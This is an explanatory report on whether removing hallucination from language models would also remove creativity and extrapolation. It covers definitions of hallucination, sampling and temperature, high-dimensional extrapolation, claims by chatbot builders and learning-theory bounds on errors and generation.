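# Would eliminating hallucination in language models also eliminate creativity and extrapolation?

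## What do hallucination, creativity and extrapolation mean?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools run on such models. The models sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. Developers have spent years trying to eliminate them. Some engineers and executives think a model invents falsehoods and produces new ideas by the same process, so removing one would remove the other. Their opponents argue that good new ideas depend on knowing well what is true. Part of the disagreement is about words, because people use "hallucination", "creativity" and "extrapolation" in different senses.

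### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token according to those probabilities, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

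p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Developers can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the program picks a token, usually by setting the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47, 33 and 19 percent. At a temperature close to zero, the program picks the most likely token every time. A higher temperature makes unusual continuations more common, but it adds no information about which continuations are true. If the most likely date in the model's distribution is wrong, a temperature near zero produces the same wrong date on every attempt.

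The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that it assigns the highest possible probability to a vast collection of human text. In post-training, which is shorter, the model generates answers, people or automatic checks score them, and further adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this stage to make answers more correct, complete and appropriate, and can also use it to encourage abstention, which means answers such as "I don't know".

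Many products add retrieval. The model writes a search query, the surrounding program fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model continues from there. The sampling loop stays the same, but the tokens now depend on a page that contains the answer as well as on what the model learned in training.

### Three meanings of hallucination

Under the most common definition, which this report calls the falsehood definition, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A hallucination that invents a specific detail, such as a date, a citation or the name of a software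 package, is a fabrication. Because the model must present the statement as true, the falsehood definition excludes a dragon in a short story and a wrong guess that the model labels as a guess.

Kalai and colleagues also note a common alternative definition, under which a hallucination is any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. This grounding definition doesn't depend on truth, so a popular misconception that a model repeats from the web is not a hallucination, but on a strict reading, a correct result that nobody had written down before is one. In a case Franceschelli and Musolesi describe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simplified a set of expressions in theoretical physics, found a pattern in them and proposed a general formula, which another version of the model then proved. Because the formula was in no training text, it counts as a hallucination under the strict grounding definition.

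This definition makes sense for the tools it came from, which work from a source. *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely accepted division between factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or have no basis in them, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the context. An unfaithful output can be factually correct. For example, if a news summary gives a politician's age and the article does not, the editor has a problem even if the age is right.

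The broadest definition of hallucination covers everything a model generates. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has used the word this way, describing hallucination as all that these models ever do. Under this definition, a model that correctly names Paris as the capital of France has still hallucinated, because it sampled "Paris" from a probability distribution exactly as it would sample a wrong birthday.

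Two of these definitions imply that eliminating hallucination would eliminate creativity, regardless of any experiment. Under the blanket definition, a model without hallucination generates nothing, so it can't be creative, do arithmetic or spell. Under the grounding definition, a ban on ungrounded output is also a ban on new ideas, because a new idea is by nature absent from the training data and the prompt. One could loosen this definition by counting whatever follows logically from known material as grounded. That would allow a newly derived theorem but still exclude conjectures and the plots of novels, which don't follow logically from known material and are central examples of what people call creative.

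If hallucination means asserting falsehoods, the definition alone doesn't settle whether a model could stop hallucinating and still produce new ideas, because a new idea may be true, false or neither. The answer depends on how models and training methods behave, and on mathematical results such as the proof by Kalai and colleagues that pretraining leads to some errors even on error-free text.

The survey by Jiang and colleagues likens heliocentrism, the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, to a factuality hallucination that turned out to be fruitful, since scholars once dismissed it as a factual error. The comparison shows how easily different senses of hallucination can be confused. The Earth does go round the Sun, so Copernicus's central claim was never a hallucination under the falsehood definition. But the case does show a problem with measuring hallucination. Anyone who counts hallucinations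 has to compare a model's statements with some accepted record, and that record can be wrong, especially about new ideas. Training models to agree with it would penalise correct new ideas like Copernicus's along with the fabricated birthdays.

### Creativity as novelty plus value

Psychologists have proposed more than a hundred definitions of creativity, but most share two conditions. In the standard definition, by Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, a creative product is both original and effective, meaning useful or appropriate for its purpose. The philosopher Margaret Boden added surprise as a third condition. Originality alone is easy to achieve, since a language model at a high enough temperature will produce strings of words that no one has written before, but nearly all of them will be worthless.

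What counts as value depends on the task. A poem may be valuable for its beauty, and a program is valuable if it works. Franceschelli and Musolesi list correctness among the forms that value can take, and it is the one that matters when the task is to report facts. A fabricated citation is original in the sense that no such article exists, but it has no value to a reader who wants to find the article. A hallucination in a factual task is therefore not a creative product, although it might prompt somebody to think of one.

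The psychologist J. P. Guilford distinguished two kinds of thinking in creative work. Divergent production is a search for many answers to an open problem, such as listing uses for a brick, while convergent production is a search for the one answer that a problem demands. In a language model, divergent creativity is the ability to produce many different ideas, and convergent creativity is the ability to find a solution that satisfies all the constraints. Guilford's tradition ties creativity more closely to the divergent kind, and its tests score the number of responses, their statistical rarity, their spread over categories and their detail. Truth is hardly a factor in these tests, because a use for a brick is not true or false. The success of a mathematical proof or a circuit, however, depends almost entirely on meeting the constraints. A training method could easily make a model's ideas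 less varied but its solutions better, so a claim that a method harms "creativity" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the researchers tested.

Some theorists think creativity can't be judged from the product alone. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) discusses Runco's later view that a creator must also have authenticity and intent, and that the output of AI, which lacks them, is "pseudo-creativity". This is a serious position about who deserves credit for an idea, but it has little bearing on whether a model with fewer hallucinations would produce fewer ideas worth having, which one can judge from the ideas.

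### Interpolation, extrapolation and invention

Extrapolation, a term from curve fitting, means estimating beyond the known cases. Estimating between them is called interpolation. Suppose we know only that a skydiver falls about 5 metres in the first second, 19 metres in two seconds and 42 metres in three. We can interpolate to estimate the distance at two and a half seconds. A straight line between the last two points gives about 31 metres and a smooth curve through all three gives about 29, so the choice of method hardly matters. But if we extrapolate to ten seconds, the line gives about 200 metres and the curve about 455. The true figure is roughly 350, because air resistance has little effect in the first three seconds but a large effect later in the fall.

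This picture has one dimension, while the data that models handle have thousands. Much of the talk about AI is based on this picture, in which interpolation looks safe and derivative and extrapolation looks risky and original. A model confined to the facts would then seem able only to interpolate.

Researchers extend this idea using the convex hull of the training data, which in two dimensions is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. Predicting for a new input inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting for one outside it is extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) applies a 1988 theorem to this definition. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, as d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull approaches one if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points,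 and zero if there are fewer. As a rough guide, that threshold is about 50 points in 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion in 100. A picture in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, consists of 150,528 numbers, each of which is a dimension.

In high dimensions, nearly all of a shape's volume lies close to its surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) pointed out. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5 percent of the radius holds more than 99 percent of the volume. A new point almost always lands in that outer shell, most of which lies outside the hull of a finite sample.

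Having far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels would not by itself put new pictures inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial data on a one-dimensional curve that wound through many dimensions, and new points on the curve still fell outside the hull unless the sample was enormous. They also tested a trained image network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90 to 95 percent of test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. With 30 numbers, the share was 14 percent for handwritten digits, 1 percent for ImageNet and zero for a third collection, CIFAR.

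Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the result. Bonnasse-Gahot used a second network to compress the activity of a classifier's last hidden layer into the few dimensions along which it varies, and found that most test samples lie inside the hull in that smaller space. Whether a network is interpolating or extrapolating on a given input therefore depends on the space in which the hull is drawn. Bonnasse-Gahot also finds that being inside the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion for how well a network performs, which is close to the conclusion of the disputed work.

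Both sides accept that networks classify new pictures well whether or not those pictures lie outside the hull. Extrapolation in the geometric sense is therefore routine, and it often gives the right answer. A model that abstained whenever an input lay outside the hull of its raw training data would almost always abstain. The experiments used pictures, but the same geometry applies to language models, which also represent text as long lists of numbers. Even a purely factual model would have to extrapolate constantly. The skydiver's case suggests that an input's position matters less than whether the regularity in the known cases still holds in the new one.

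Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led Google DeepMind until August 2026 (Huxiu, *DeepMind往事*, 2026), uses the word for something much rarer. According to Budd and Scarfe, he described three tiers of creativity in a 2023 talk: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. Interpolation, the lowest tier, fits what he later called a pastiche of what is known, in an interview with Kantrowitz (*Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*). AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, seems to belong in the middle tier, extrapolation. In a conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis credited it with strategies that centuries of professional play had missed, but added that there are further levels of creativity. Invention would mean devising a game as elegant as Go, an example he gives in Hassabis and Manyika (*AI as the Ultimate Tool for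 Science*, 2026), or posing a deep conjecture rather than solving one. As a test, he suggests training a system on knowledge up to 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. In early 2026 he thought that current systems would clearly fail.

Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, offers a geometric counterpart to the top tier. If all the data lie on a line in a plane, one can ask about values between the points, further along the line, or off the line altogether. Ord calls the last of these hyperpolation. For the skydiver, it would be a question about falling on the Moon when every measurement comes from Earth. Franceschelli and Musolesi link hyperpolation to what Boden called transformational creativity, which changes the rules of a domain instead of exploring within them. They class the GPT-5.2 formula as extrapolation, and argue that AI agents interpolate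 and extrapolate but do not yet hyperpolate, mainly because a model samples from patterns in human text. They allow an exception where post-training has pushed a model away from those patterns. That exception is large, since post-training can reward answers that work whether or not they resemble anything a person wrote. They also concede that nobody has a good general test for transformational creativity.

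On Hassabis's scale, extrapolation is an achievement but ranks below invention, which may be what people have in mind when they fear for a model's originality. The definition of hallucination as falsehood also applies least evenly to invention. A new game or style of painting cannot be a hallucination under that definition because it is not a claim about the world, but a new theory of gravity could be, and no one can be sure it is not false until someone tests it.

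## Why would removing hallucination remove creativity?

In 2023, people building chatbots brought the claim that hallucination and creativity are inseparable to a wide audience through posts and interviews. Each made the claim in a few sentences, without a detailed argument. Researchers have since tried to supply one, and some have dropped the builders' qualifications.

### The claim as chatbot builders made it

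Mikhail Parakhin, who then ran Microsoft's Bing chatbot, wrote that "Hallucinations = creativity" in a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) copied to a blog on 24 February. Parakhin explained that Bing looks for the most probable continuation of a text and sometimes reaches one that no person has ever written. He said engineers could clamp down on this, but the result was a "super-boring" chatbot that kept answering "I don't know" or only read out search results, and was sometimes wrong even then. He also complained that Bing lacked a less confident tone for such cases.

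In September 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce that much of the value of language models is tied to the fact that they hallucinate. In the conversation, which Salesforce published as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said that people who only want to look something up already have good databases. He wanted models to be creative or factual as the user required. He said OpenAI could do the "naive thing" and tell a model never to say anything it was not completely sure about, but the model would then lack "the magic that people like so much".

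Altman had already spoken of a balance between creativity and perfect accuracy at an event in Delhi that June, where he predicted that hallucination would be a much smaller problem within two years. O'Brien (2023) reported the remark in an Associated Press article about experts who doubted that developers could ever cure hallucination. The article also quoted Shane Orlick, president of the AI copywriting company Jasper, who called hallucinations "an added bonus" because they gave marketing customers angles they would never have thought of. Hallucinations are less welcome in the work of Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist at the Delhi event. He works on systems that invent recipes, where one hallucinated ingredient can make a dish inedible.

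Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, gave the best-developed version of the claim in a post that Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* dates to 9 December 2023. He called language models "dream machines" and said that a prompt starts the dream, which people call hallucination only when it strays into falsehood. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports that he placed search engines at the opposite extreme, saying that they dream "0%" and have a "creativity problem" because they can only return existing documents. Karpathy called hallucination the model's greatest feature, but he also said that an assistant such as ChatGPT, which is a larger system built around a model, does have a hallucination problem and that engineers should fix it. The remedies he listed included retrieval, comparing several samples and using tools.

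To address hallucination, Parakhin wanted a more tentative tone, Altman wanted a model that could switch between invention and fact, and Karpathy wanted to fix the assistant without stopping the underlying model from hallucinating.

### Stronger versions from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers go further. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe creativity and factuality as "fundamentally at odds" and express the conflict as an equation:

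A + α · C = κ

Here A measures how often a model's outputs are accurate, C measures how original or varied they are, α is the weight on creativity, and κ is the model's total capacity. If κ cannot change, any increase in C must reduce A. But Mohsin and colleagues assume this fixed total rather than derive it, so the equation restates the trade-off and is not evidence for it. Even if such a limit exists, a model that uses its capacity poorly would be below it and could improve in both accuracy and creativity.

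Mohsin and colleagues also argue informally that improvisation requires hallucination. They reason that a model producing only text from its training data would never hallucinate and would never create anything, so a creative model has to produce text from outside that data. But if hallucinations are false statements, a model limited to its training data would still hallucinate, because it would repeat the falsehoods in that data. They put the share of demonstrably false claims in common web collections at 2 to 3 percent. They also count text from outside the training data as hallucination only when it introduces factual errors, so new text without errors is not hallucination by their definition.

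Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, offer the most exact version. They define innovation as the share of a model's output that does not appear in its training data, and they prove that a model which innovates will hallucinate with high probability. The core of the reasoning is short. Suppose the world contains at most K facts, U statements are absent from the training data, and each of those U statements is equally likely to be a fact. Then for a model with innovation rate g:

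expected hallucination rate ≥ g · (1 − K/U)

If 20 percent of a model's output is new, and at most one in a million unseen statements is true, then almost all of that 20 percent is false.

The proof depends on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, where someone who has never seen the date has little reason to prefer one day to another, but not for arithmetic. The statements "4,817 plus 2,096 is 6,913" and "4,817 plus 2,096 is 6,914" may both be missing from the training data, but anyone who can add knows which is true. The assumption therefore rules out generalisation from the start. Das and Srivastava also use a definition close to the grounding one: for a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a fact is whatever Wikipedia contains.

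Other researchers treat hallucination as useful. *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)* (2025) proposes amplifying it where accuracy is not the goal. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) introduces a benchmark across ten scientific fields that divides hallucinations into "intelligent" and "defective" ones, and regards the intelligent ones as a resource for innovation. That division is hard to reconcile with the claim that good and bad hallucinations are inseparable. If a test can distinguish them after the model has produced them, engineers can withhold the defective ones, though the model would still have to generate both.

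### The argument step by step

The statements above suggest an argument of this form:

1. Solving a new problem requires going beyond the known facts.
2. Going beyond the known facts risks error.
3. In a language model, the same mechanism produces the successful steps beyond the known facts and the errors.
4. Therefore, suppressing the errors also suppresses the solutions.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since a problem whose answer is on record is not new. But some ways of going beyond the record are much safer than others. Budd and Scarfe use the product of 127,763 and 44,554, which is 5,692,352,702, to show that a calculator can give someone new knowledge without being intelligent. Probably nobody had written that product down before, yet there was almost no risk of error, because the calculator reliably applies the rules that determine the answer. The risk in premise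 2 is serious when what is known only suggests a conclusion, as with a diagnosis or a scientific conjecture. Much creative work involves both kinds of reasoning. A mathematician has to guess which route to a proof looks promising, and a bad guess wastes time, but it does not produce a false theorem if the finished proof is sound.

Hallucination and creativity share a mechanism in the sense that the same sampling loop produces every token, including those in ordinary true statements. But a common origin doesn't make selective removal impossible. Post-training, for example, can make wrong answers about capital cities rarer without making right ones rarer too. A shared mechanism would be an obstacle only if nothing inside or outside the model could distinguish a promising idea from a baseless one.

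Mohsin and colleagues come close to stating this condition. A model may spread its probabilities over many possible next tokens because it lacks knowledge, as with an obscure person's birthday, or because many continuations would work, as with the opening of a story. They write that varying the story doesn't make it less correct. They think the conflict arises because models have no explicit way to tell these situations apart, so the same temperature has to be used for both. On this account, the conflict is an engineering problem, because a system that could recognise its own ignorance could vary the story and abstain on the birthday. *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, an opinion column for computer scientists, also doubts that creativity and hallucination directly explain each other, and suggests that hidden factors may influence both. The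 column predicts that a model with no hallucination would still be creative, "albeit predictable", but reports no experiment.

In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether imagination and hallucination come from a shared tendency. If they did, more imaginative models should hallucinate more. The researchers gave 79 models the same 80 tasks, such as writing a story that stays within a given set of facts, and scored every answer for both imagination and hallucination. They counted any content that the task did not support as hallucination. They compared seven types of imagination with nine types of hallucination, scoring each pair in three ways. Of the 189 resulting correlations, 23 passed their statistical checks, and 22 of those were negative. For example, models that were good at analogies were less likely to carry a relation over into a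 field where it doesn't hold.

Tang and colleagues' data are too weak to support their conclusion that imagination is an antidote to hallucination. Their benchmark rewards novelty largely where the task supports it, so a model that respects the given facts tends to score high on imagination and low on hallucination partly because of how the scoring works. The overall correlation between the two was −0.41 on the automatic scores but only −0.14 when people rated the same answers, and it shrank to −0.09 after a control for general ability. The study also compares different models with one another, so it doesn't show what happens when engineers reduce hallucination in a single model. It still counts against the simple version of premise 3, because if that version were true, a strong positive correlation should have appeared somewhere.

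### Risking an error and asserting a falsehood

The argument is weakest in the step from premise 2 to the conclusion. Suppose a chemist asks for ways to improve a reaction, and a model can generate ten ideas, each with an independent 30 percent chance of working. Under the rule that Altman called naive, the model would offer none of them, because none is certain to work. If it presents all ten as untested ideas, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. On average seven will fail, but the answer contains no false claims. If the model presented all ten as established methods, the chemist would get the same ideas, along with about seven hallucinations.

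So the argument works against a ban on uncertain statements, which is what Altman argued against, but not against a ban on false assertions. Parakhin's remark about tone also supports this conclusion. If Bing had sounded unsure when it had reason to be, it would have hallucinated less, under the falsehood definition, and could still have offered all the same ideas.

The distinction is harder to apply in practice. A model can label its guesses only if it can recognise them, and training that rewards abstention may suppress good ideas along with fabrications. Yan, Zhang and colleagues also point out in *Beyond Noise* that models working on creative tasks that need expert knowledge often produce ideas that no one can currently verify. A grader that checks ideas against accepted knowledge would penalise these, as it would have penalised Copernicus's idea that the Earth orbits the Sun.

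Greek poetry provides a small example of what crude suppression of hallucination might remove. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) examined the words that models invented when they had to satisfy a rhyme-checking program. Claude 4.5 coined θάρραμα, which can be read as a blend of the Greek words for courage and dawn. GPT-4o produced almost no nonsense words, but also fewer good coinages. A coined word in a poem is not a hallucination under the falsehood definition, but training that punished every word missing from the dictionary would still discourage it.

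A more difficult objection is that people sometimes seem to make discoveries with the help of false beliefs. Nielsen, in *Is there a tension between creativity and accuracy?*, quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who told himself that his competitors were on the wrong track and he was on the right one. Feynman eventually gave up his original idea, but by then the work had led him to something else. Joseph Weber, who pioneered the search for gravitational waves, believed for decades in detectors that did not work as he thought. Yet leaders of LIGO, the project that later detected the waves, have credited his work as a major stimulus. Nielsen argues that new ideas are usually wrong in many ways at first, and that researchers may need a "creative cocoon" of encouraging stories to protect an idea from their own doubts.

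The writer Julia Galef, debating the point with Nielsen, replied that people can temporarily suspend disbelief and work on an idea as if they were certain of it. Nielsen thinks that Feynman and Weber were practising an extreme form of this. In either case, false confidence motivates people to keep going, and a language model has no obvious need for it. A program can assign a model a thousand attempts at a line of research with a 1 percent chance of success, and still record the chance as 1 percent. Nielsen's cases are better evidence against discarding odd ideas early than for presenting them as true.

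### Search and evaluation

Oliver Bown, who studies creative uses of AI, answered Altman directly in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, which describes creativity as a search combined with an evaluation of what the search finds. A creative problem has no known recipe, so the search has to be blind, like a radar sweep that covers an area systematically because the target's location is unknown. The evaluation then requires some idea of what one is looking for. Brainstorming deliberately separates the two stages by having participants produce as many ideas as they can before judging them. False ideas do no harm in the first stage, because nobody has yet claimed that they are true. People can do both stages in their own heads, Bown writes, "without mistaking our imagination for fact".

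Bown agrees with Karpathy that one might as well call everything a language model produces a hallucination, since the model does not check its words against the world. The linguist Emily Bender takes a similar view, telling O'Brien that language models "are designed to make things up". But they draw different conclusions. Karpathy considered this the models' greatest feature, Bender considered it a flaw that nobody can fix, and Bown saw a generator of ideas that needs a discerning person to evaluate them. As an example of missing evaluation, Bown describes a supermarket app that invented recipes from the contents of a shopping basket and recommended an original drink that would have given off chlorine gas.

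Bown grants that temporarily suspending disbelief may help creativity. This is compatible with his account, in which the generating stage can be loose while the evaluating stage stays strict. The account is dated in one respect, because it leaves the final evaluation to the user. Bown did note that a version of GPT which ran its own code and adapted to the results was getting closer to evaluating its own output. Developers now often pair a model with an automatic verifier, such as a test suite or a proof checker. This strengthens Bown's reply, since such a system can discard many of its false guesses before anyone sees them.

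### Knowing what already exists

Another reply is that hallucination is an obstacle to creativity. A researcher who had written at length on creativity and open-endedness, the study of processes that keep producing new things, argued this in December 2023. To aim at something new, one has to know what already exists. A model that knows this poorly will describe things that don't exist as real, and will also present existing things as its own inventions. Asked for an innovative recipe or a new genre of music, it often describes one that somebody has already proposed. If false facts and false novelty share this cause, then curing hallucination by fixing that cause should make models more creative.

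The history of art gives the idea some support. O'Reilly's *AI Hallucinations* observes that Bach and Thelonious Monk knew their traditions closely and changed one or two things drastically while leaving the rest alone. The article also raises the possibility of training a model to produce better hallucinations instead of fewer, so it evidently doesn't treat knowledge of a tradition as ruling out this kind of invention.

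False novelty and hallucination are even more closely related than the reply suggests. "This idea is new" is a factual claim, so a model hallucinates when it wrongly makes that claim. A model that never hallucinated would therefore never pass off an old idea as new. But it might have no new idea to offer, just as a scholar can know a field thoroughly and add nothing to it. Knowing what exists helps to weed out old ideas and may show where the gaps are, but it doesn't fill them.

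The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute. It comes with the suggestion that any fix that lowers hallucination without raising creative quality is probably superficial. If researchers can call a fix superficial whenever creativity fails to improve, no experiment can count against the prediction. They need to say in advance what counts as a real fix. One reasonable criterion is that the model answers more questions correctly, rather than declining more of them.

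With that criterion, the two sides make different predictions. Take a model that answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 400 wrong. Engineers could reduce the wrong answers to 100 either by teaching it the answers to 300 of those questions or by training it to say "I don't know" to the same 300. Both methods reduce hallucination equally. If errors and new ideas come from the same source and can't be separated, creativity should fall in both cases. If creativity depends on knowing what already exists, teaching the model the answers should increase it, while training the model to abstain should do little to help. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) started from the hypothesis that reducing hallucination would generally suppress creativity, but found that some methods increased divergent creativity and others decreased it.

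## Does learning theory force a choice between truth and variety?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of what an algorithm can infer from examples, and some of its theorems seem to answer the question without experiments. One shows that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. Another shows that, for most kinds of material, a generator that makes no errors will be unable to produce some valid outputs. Both theorems are correct, but how much they matter for creativity depends on what kind of facts they cover and how much variety they require.

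### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues start with the task of deciding whether a finished statement is valid, which is easier than writing one. A model that generates text in effect classifies every statement it could write as valid or invalid, so if it does this badly, its text will contain errors.

To make this exact, they divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then use the language model as a classifier. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. In the classifier's test, half of the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are random errors. The result is:

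err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that the classifier gets wrong (iiv stands for "Is it valid?"). The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the classifier accepts and the total probability that those statements have in the training source.

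The proof covers the two mistakes the classifier can make. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects valid statements, the training source puts some probability on rejected statements, and the model must put the same amount on them, to within δ. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, because each rejected one gets no more than 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

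For example, a person's birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.003. If the classifier misjudges 10 percent of the test statements, the model's error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.003 − δ, or about 0.197 − δ. A well-calibrated model would then get at least about one birthday in five wrong.

The bound is almost exact for a model with no information about a person. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies every valid statement but no errors, which makes err_iiv one half. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, and the model's true error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.7 percent.

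Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining. If a model gave the accepted statements too little probability overall, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would bring its predictions closer to the training text, so an algorithm that was still improving the model would make that change. They cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's confidence matched its accuracy well, and afterwards the match was worse.

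A model can avoid errors without violating the bound by abstaining. Suppose the training text always gives a date when someone asks for a birthday, but a model always answers "I don't know". It makes no errors, and the inequality still holds because δ is now 1. The model puts all its probability on a reply that never follows such a question in the training text. It is miscalibrated only in the sense that it imitates its training text badly, since its answers don't overstate what it knows.

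Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. As an example of a system that wouldn't hallucinate, they describe one that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They think hallucinations survive post-training largely because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

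### Arbitrary facts and learnable regularities

For some facts, one can estimate the error rate by counting. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who worked out how to estimate the chance of meeting something new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, there is roughly a 20 percent chance that the next sighting will be of a new species. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training data indicates how many are missing from it. The model may have memorised the facts that appear once, but it has to guess the missing ones.

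The full statement gives the size of the approximation. With at least 99 percent probability, and with sr as the share of training examples whose question gets an answer only once,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With sr at 20 percent, 364 wrong dates and 10 billion examples, the floor is about 19.3 percent minus δ. With only a million examples, it drops below 8 percent, so the simple rule is reliable only for very large collections.

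*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the work published in *Nature* in April 2026, gives the proof in its supplement. The main step is to suppose that the answers missing from the training data are drawn at random after training ends. This is equivalent to the original problem, because the training data held no information about those answers, and it shows that no algorithm could have learned them. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that comes close to the lower bound on errors. The model memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

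The singleton rule applies only to arbitrary facts, which Kalai and colleagues define as facts whose answers are random and independent of one another. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays, for example, doesn't help anyone work out another person's. When the answers follow a regularity, a better model can bring err_iiv close to zero, which also reduces the lower bound on the rate of generated errors.

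Their own examples include errors of this kind. Older language models called trigram models predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model makes the same prediction for both. It must therefore be wrong at least half the time on this pair, where the correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this problem. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when the researchers asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

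Much of what people want from a creative model depends on regularities. A proof follows from axioms, a program has to obey the rules of its language, and a rhyme depends on how words sound. The bound does not imply a permanent minimum error rate for such work. Some discoveries do depend on arbitrary facts, such as how many moons a distant planet has, and a model can only guess these until somebody observes them. But a model loses little creativity by abstaining on such questions. If it declines to state an unknown birthday, it gives up only a random guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

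### Generating without knowing the rules

The other theorems concern whether a generator that sees only valid examples can keep producing new valid outputs. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan framed this question as a game in 2024. They built on work from the 1960s onwards by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin on how a learner might identify a language from examples.

A "language" here is any infinite set of valid outputs, such as grammatical sentences, true statements or working programs. An opponent secretly chooses one language from a possibly infinite list of candidates, which the generator also has. The opponent then reveals the language's members one by one, in any order, so that every member eventually appears. After each example, the generator must produce an output it has not been shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the language. Any output outside the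 language counts as a hallucination, and the generator cannot abstain or label an output as a guess.

Gold and Angluin had shown that a learner usually can't work out which language the opponent chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is much easier. A single algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidates, which is any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A generator can therefore stop making errors and keep producing new outputs forever without identifying the language. However, the theorem doesn't limit how long the errors last, and in general the generator can't tell when it has made its last one.

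For example, suppose the language is either all the whole numbers from 1 upwards, or all of them except one unknown number. A cautious generator can always name a number larger than any it has seen. If the forbidden number is 7, it may name 7 early on, but once it has seen a number larger than 7, every output will be both valid and new.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm tended to produce a shrinking part of the language, and left open whether a generator could be valid and also have breadth. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed that for most lists of candidate languages it can't. Under their strict definition of breadth, the probability that the generator can produce every valid output missing from its training data must approach one as that data grows. They proved that no generator can be valid and have this kind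 of breadth if no learner could identify the language from the list. Their proof covers any system that writes one token at a time, including a language model that uses other software. Later work extended the result to other systems.

The proof is by contradiction. If a generator could produce exactly the valid outputs, a learner could work out the language by testing which strings the generator can produce. But Gold and Angluin had shown that no learner can work out the language for such lists.

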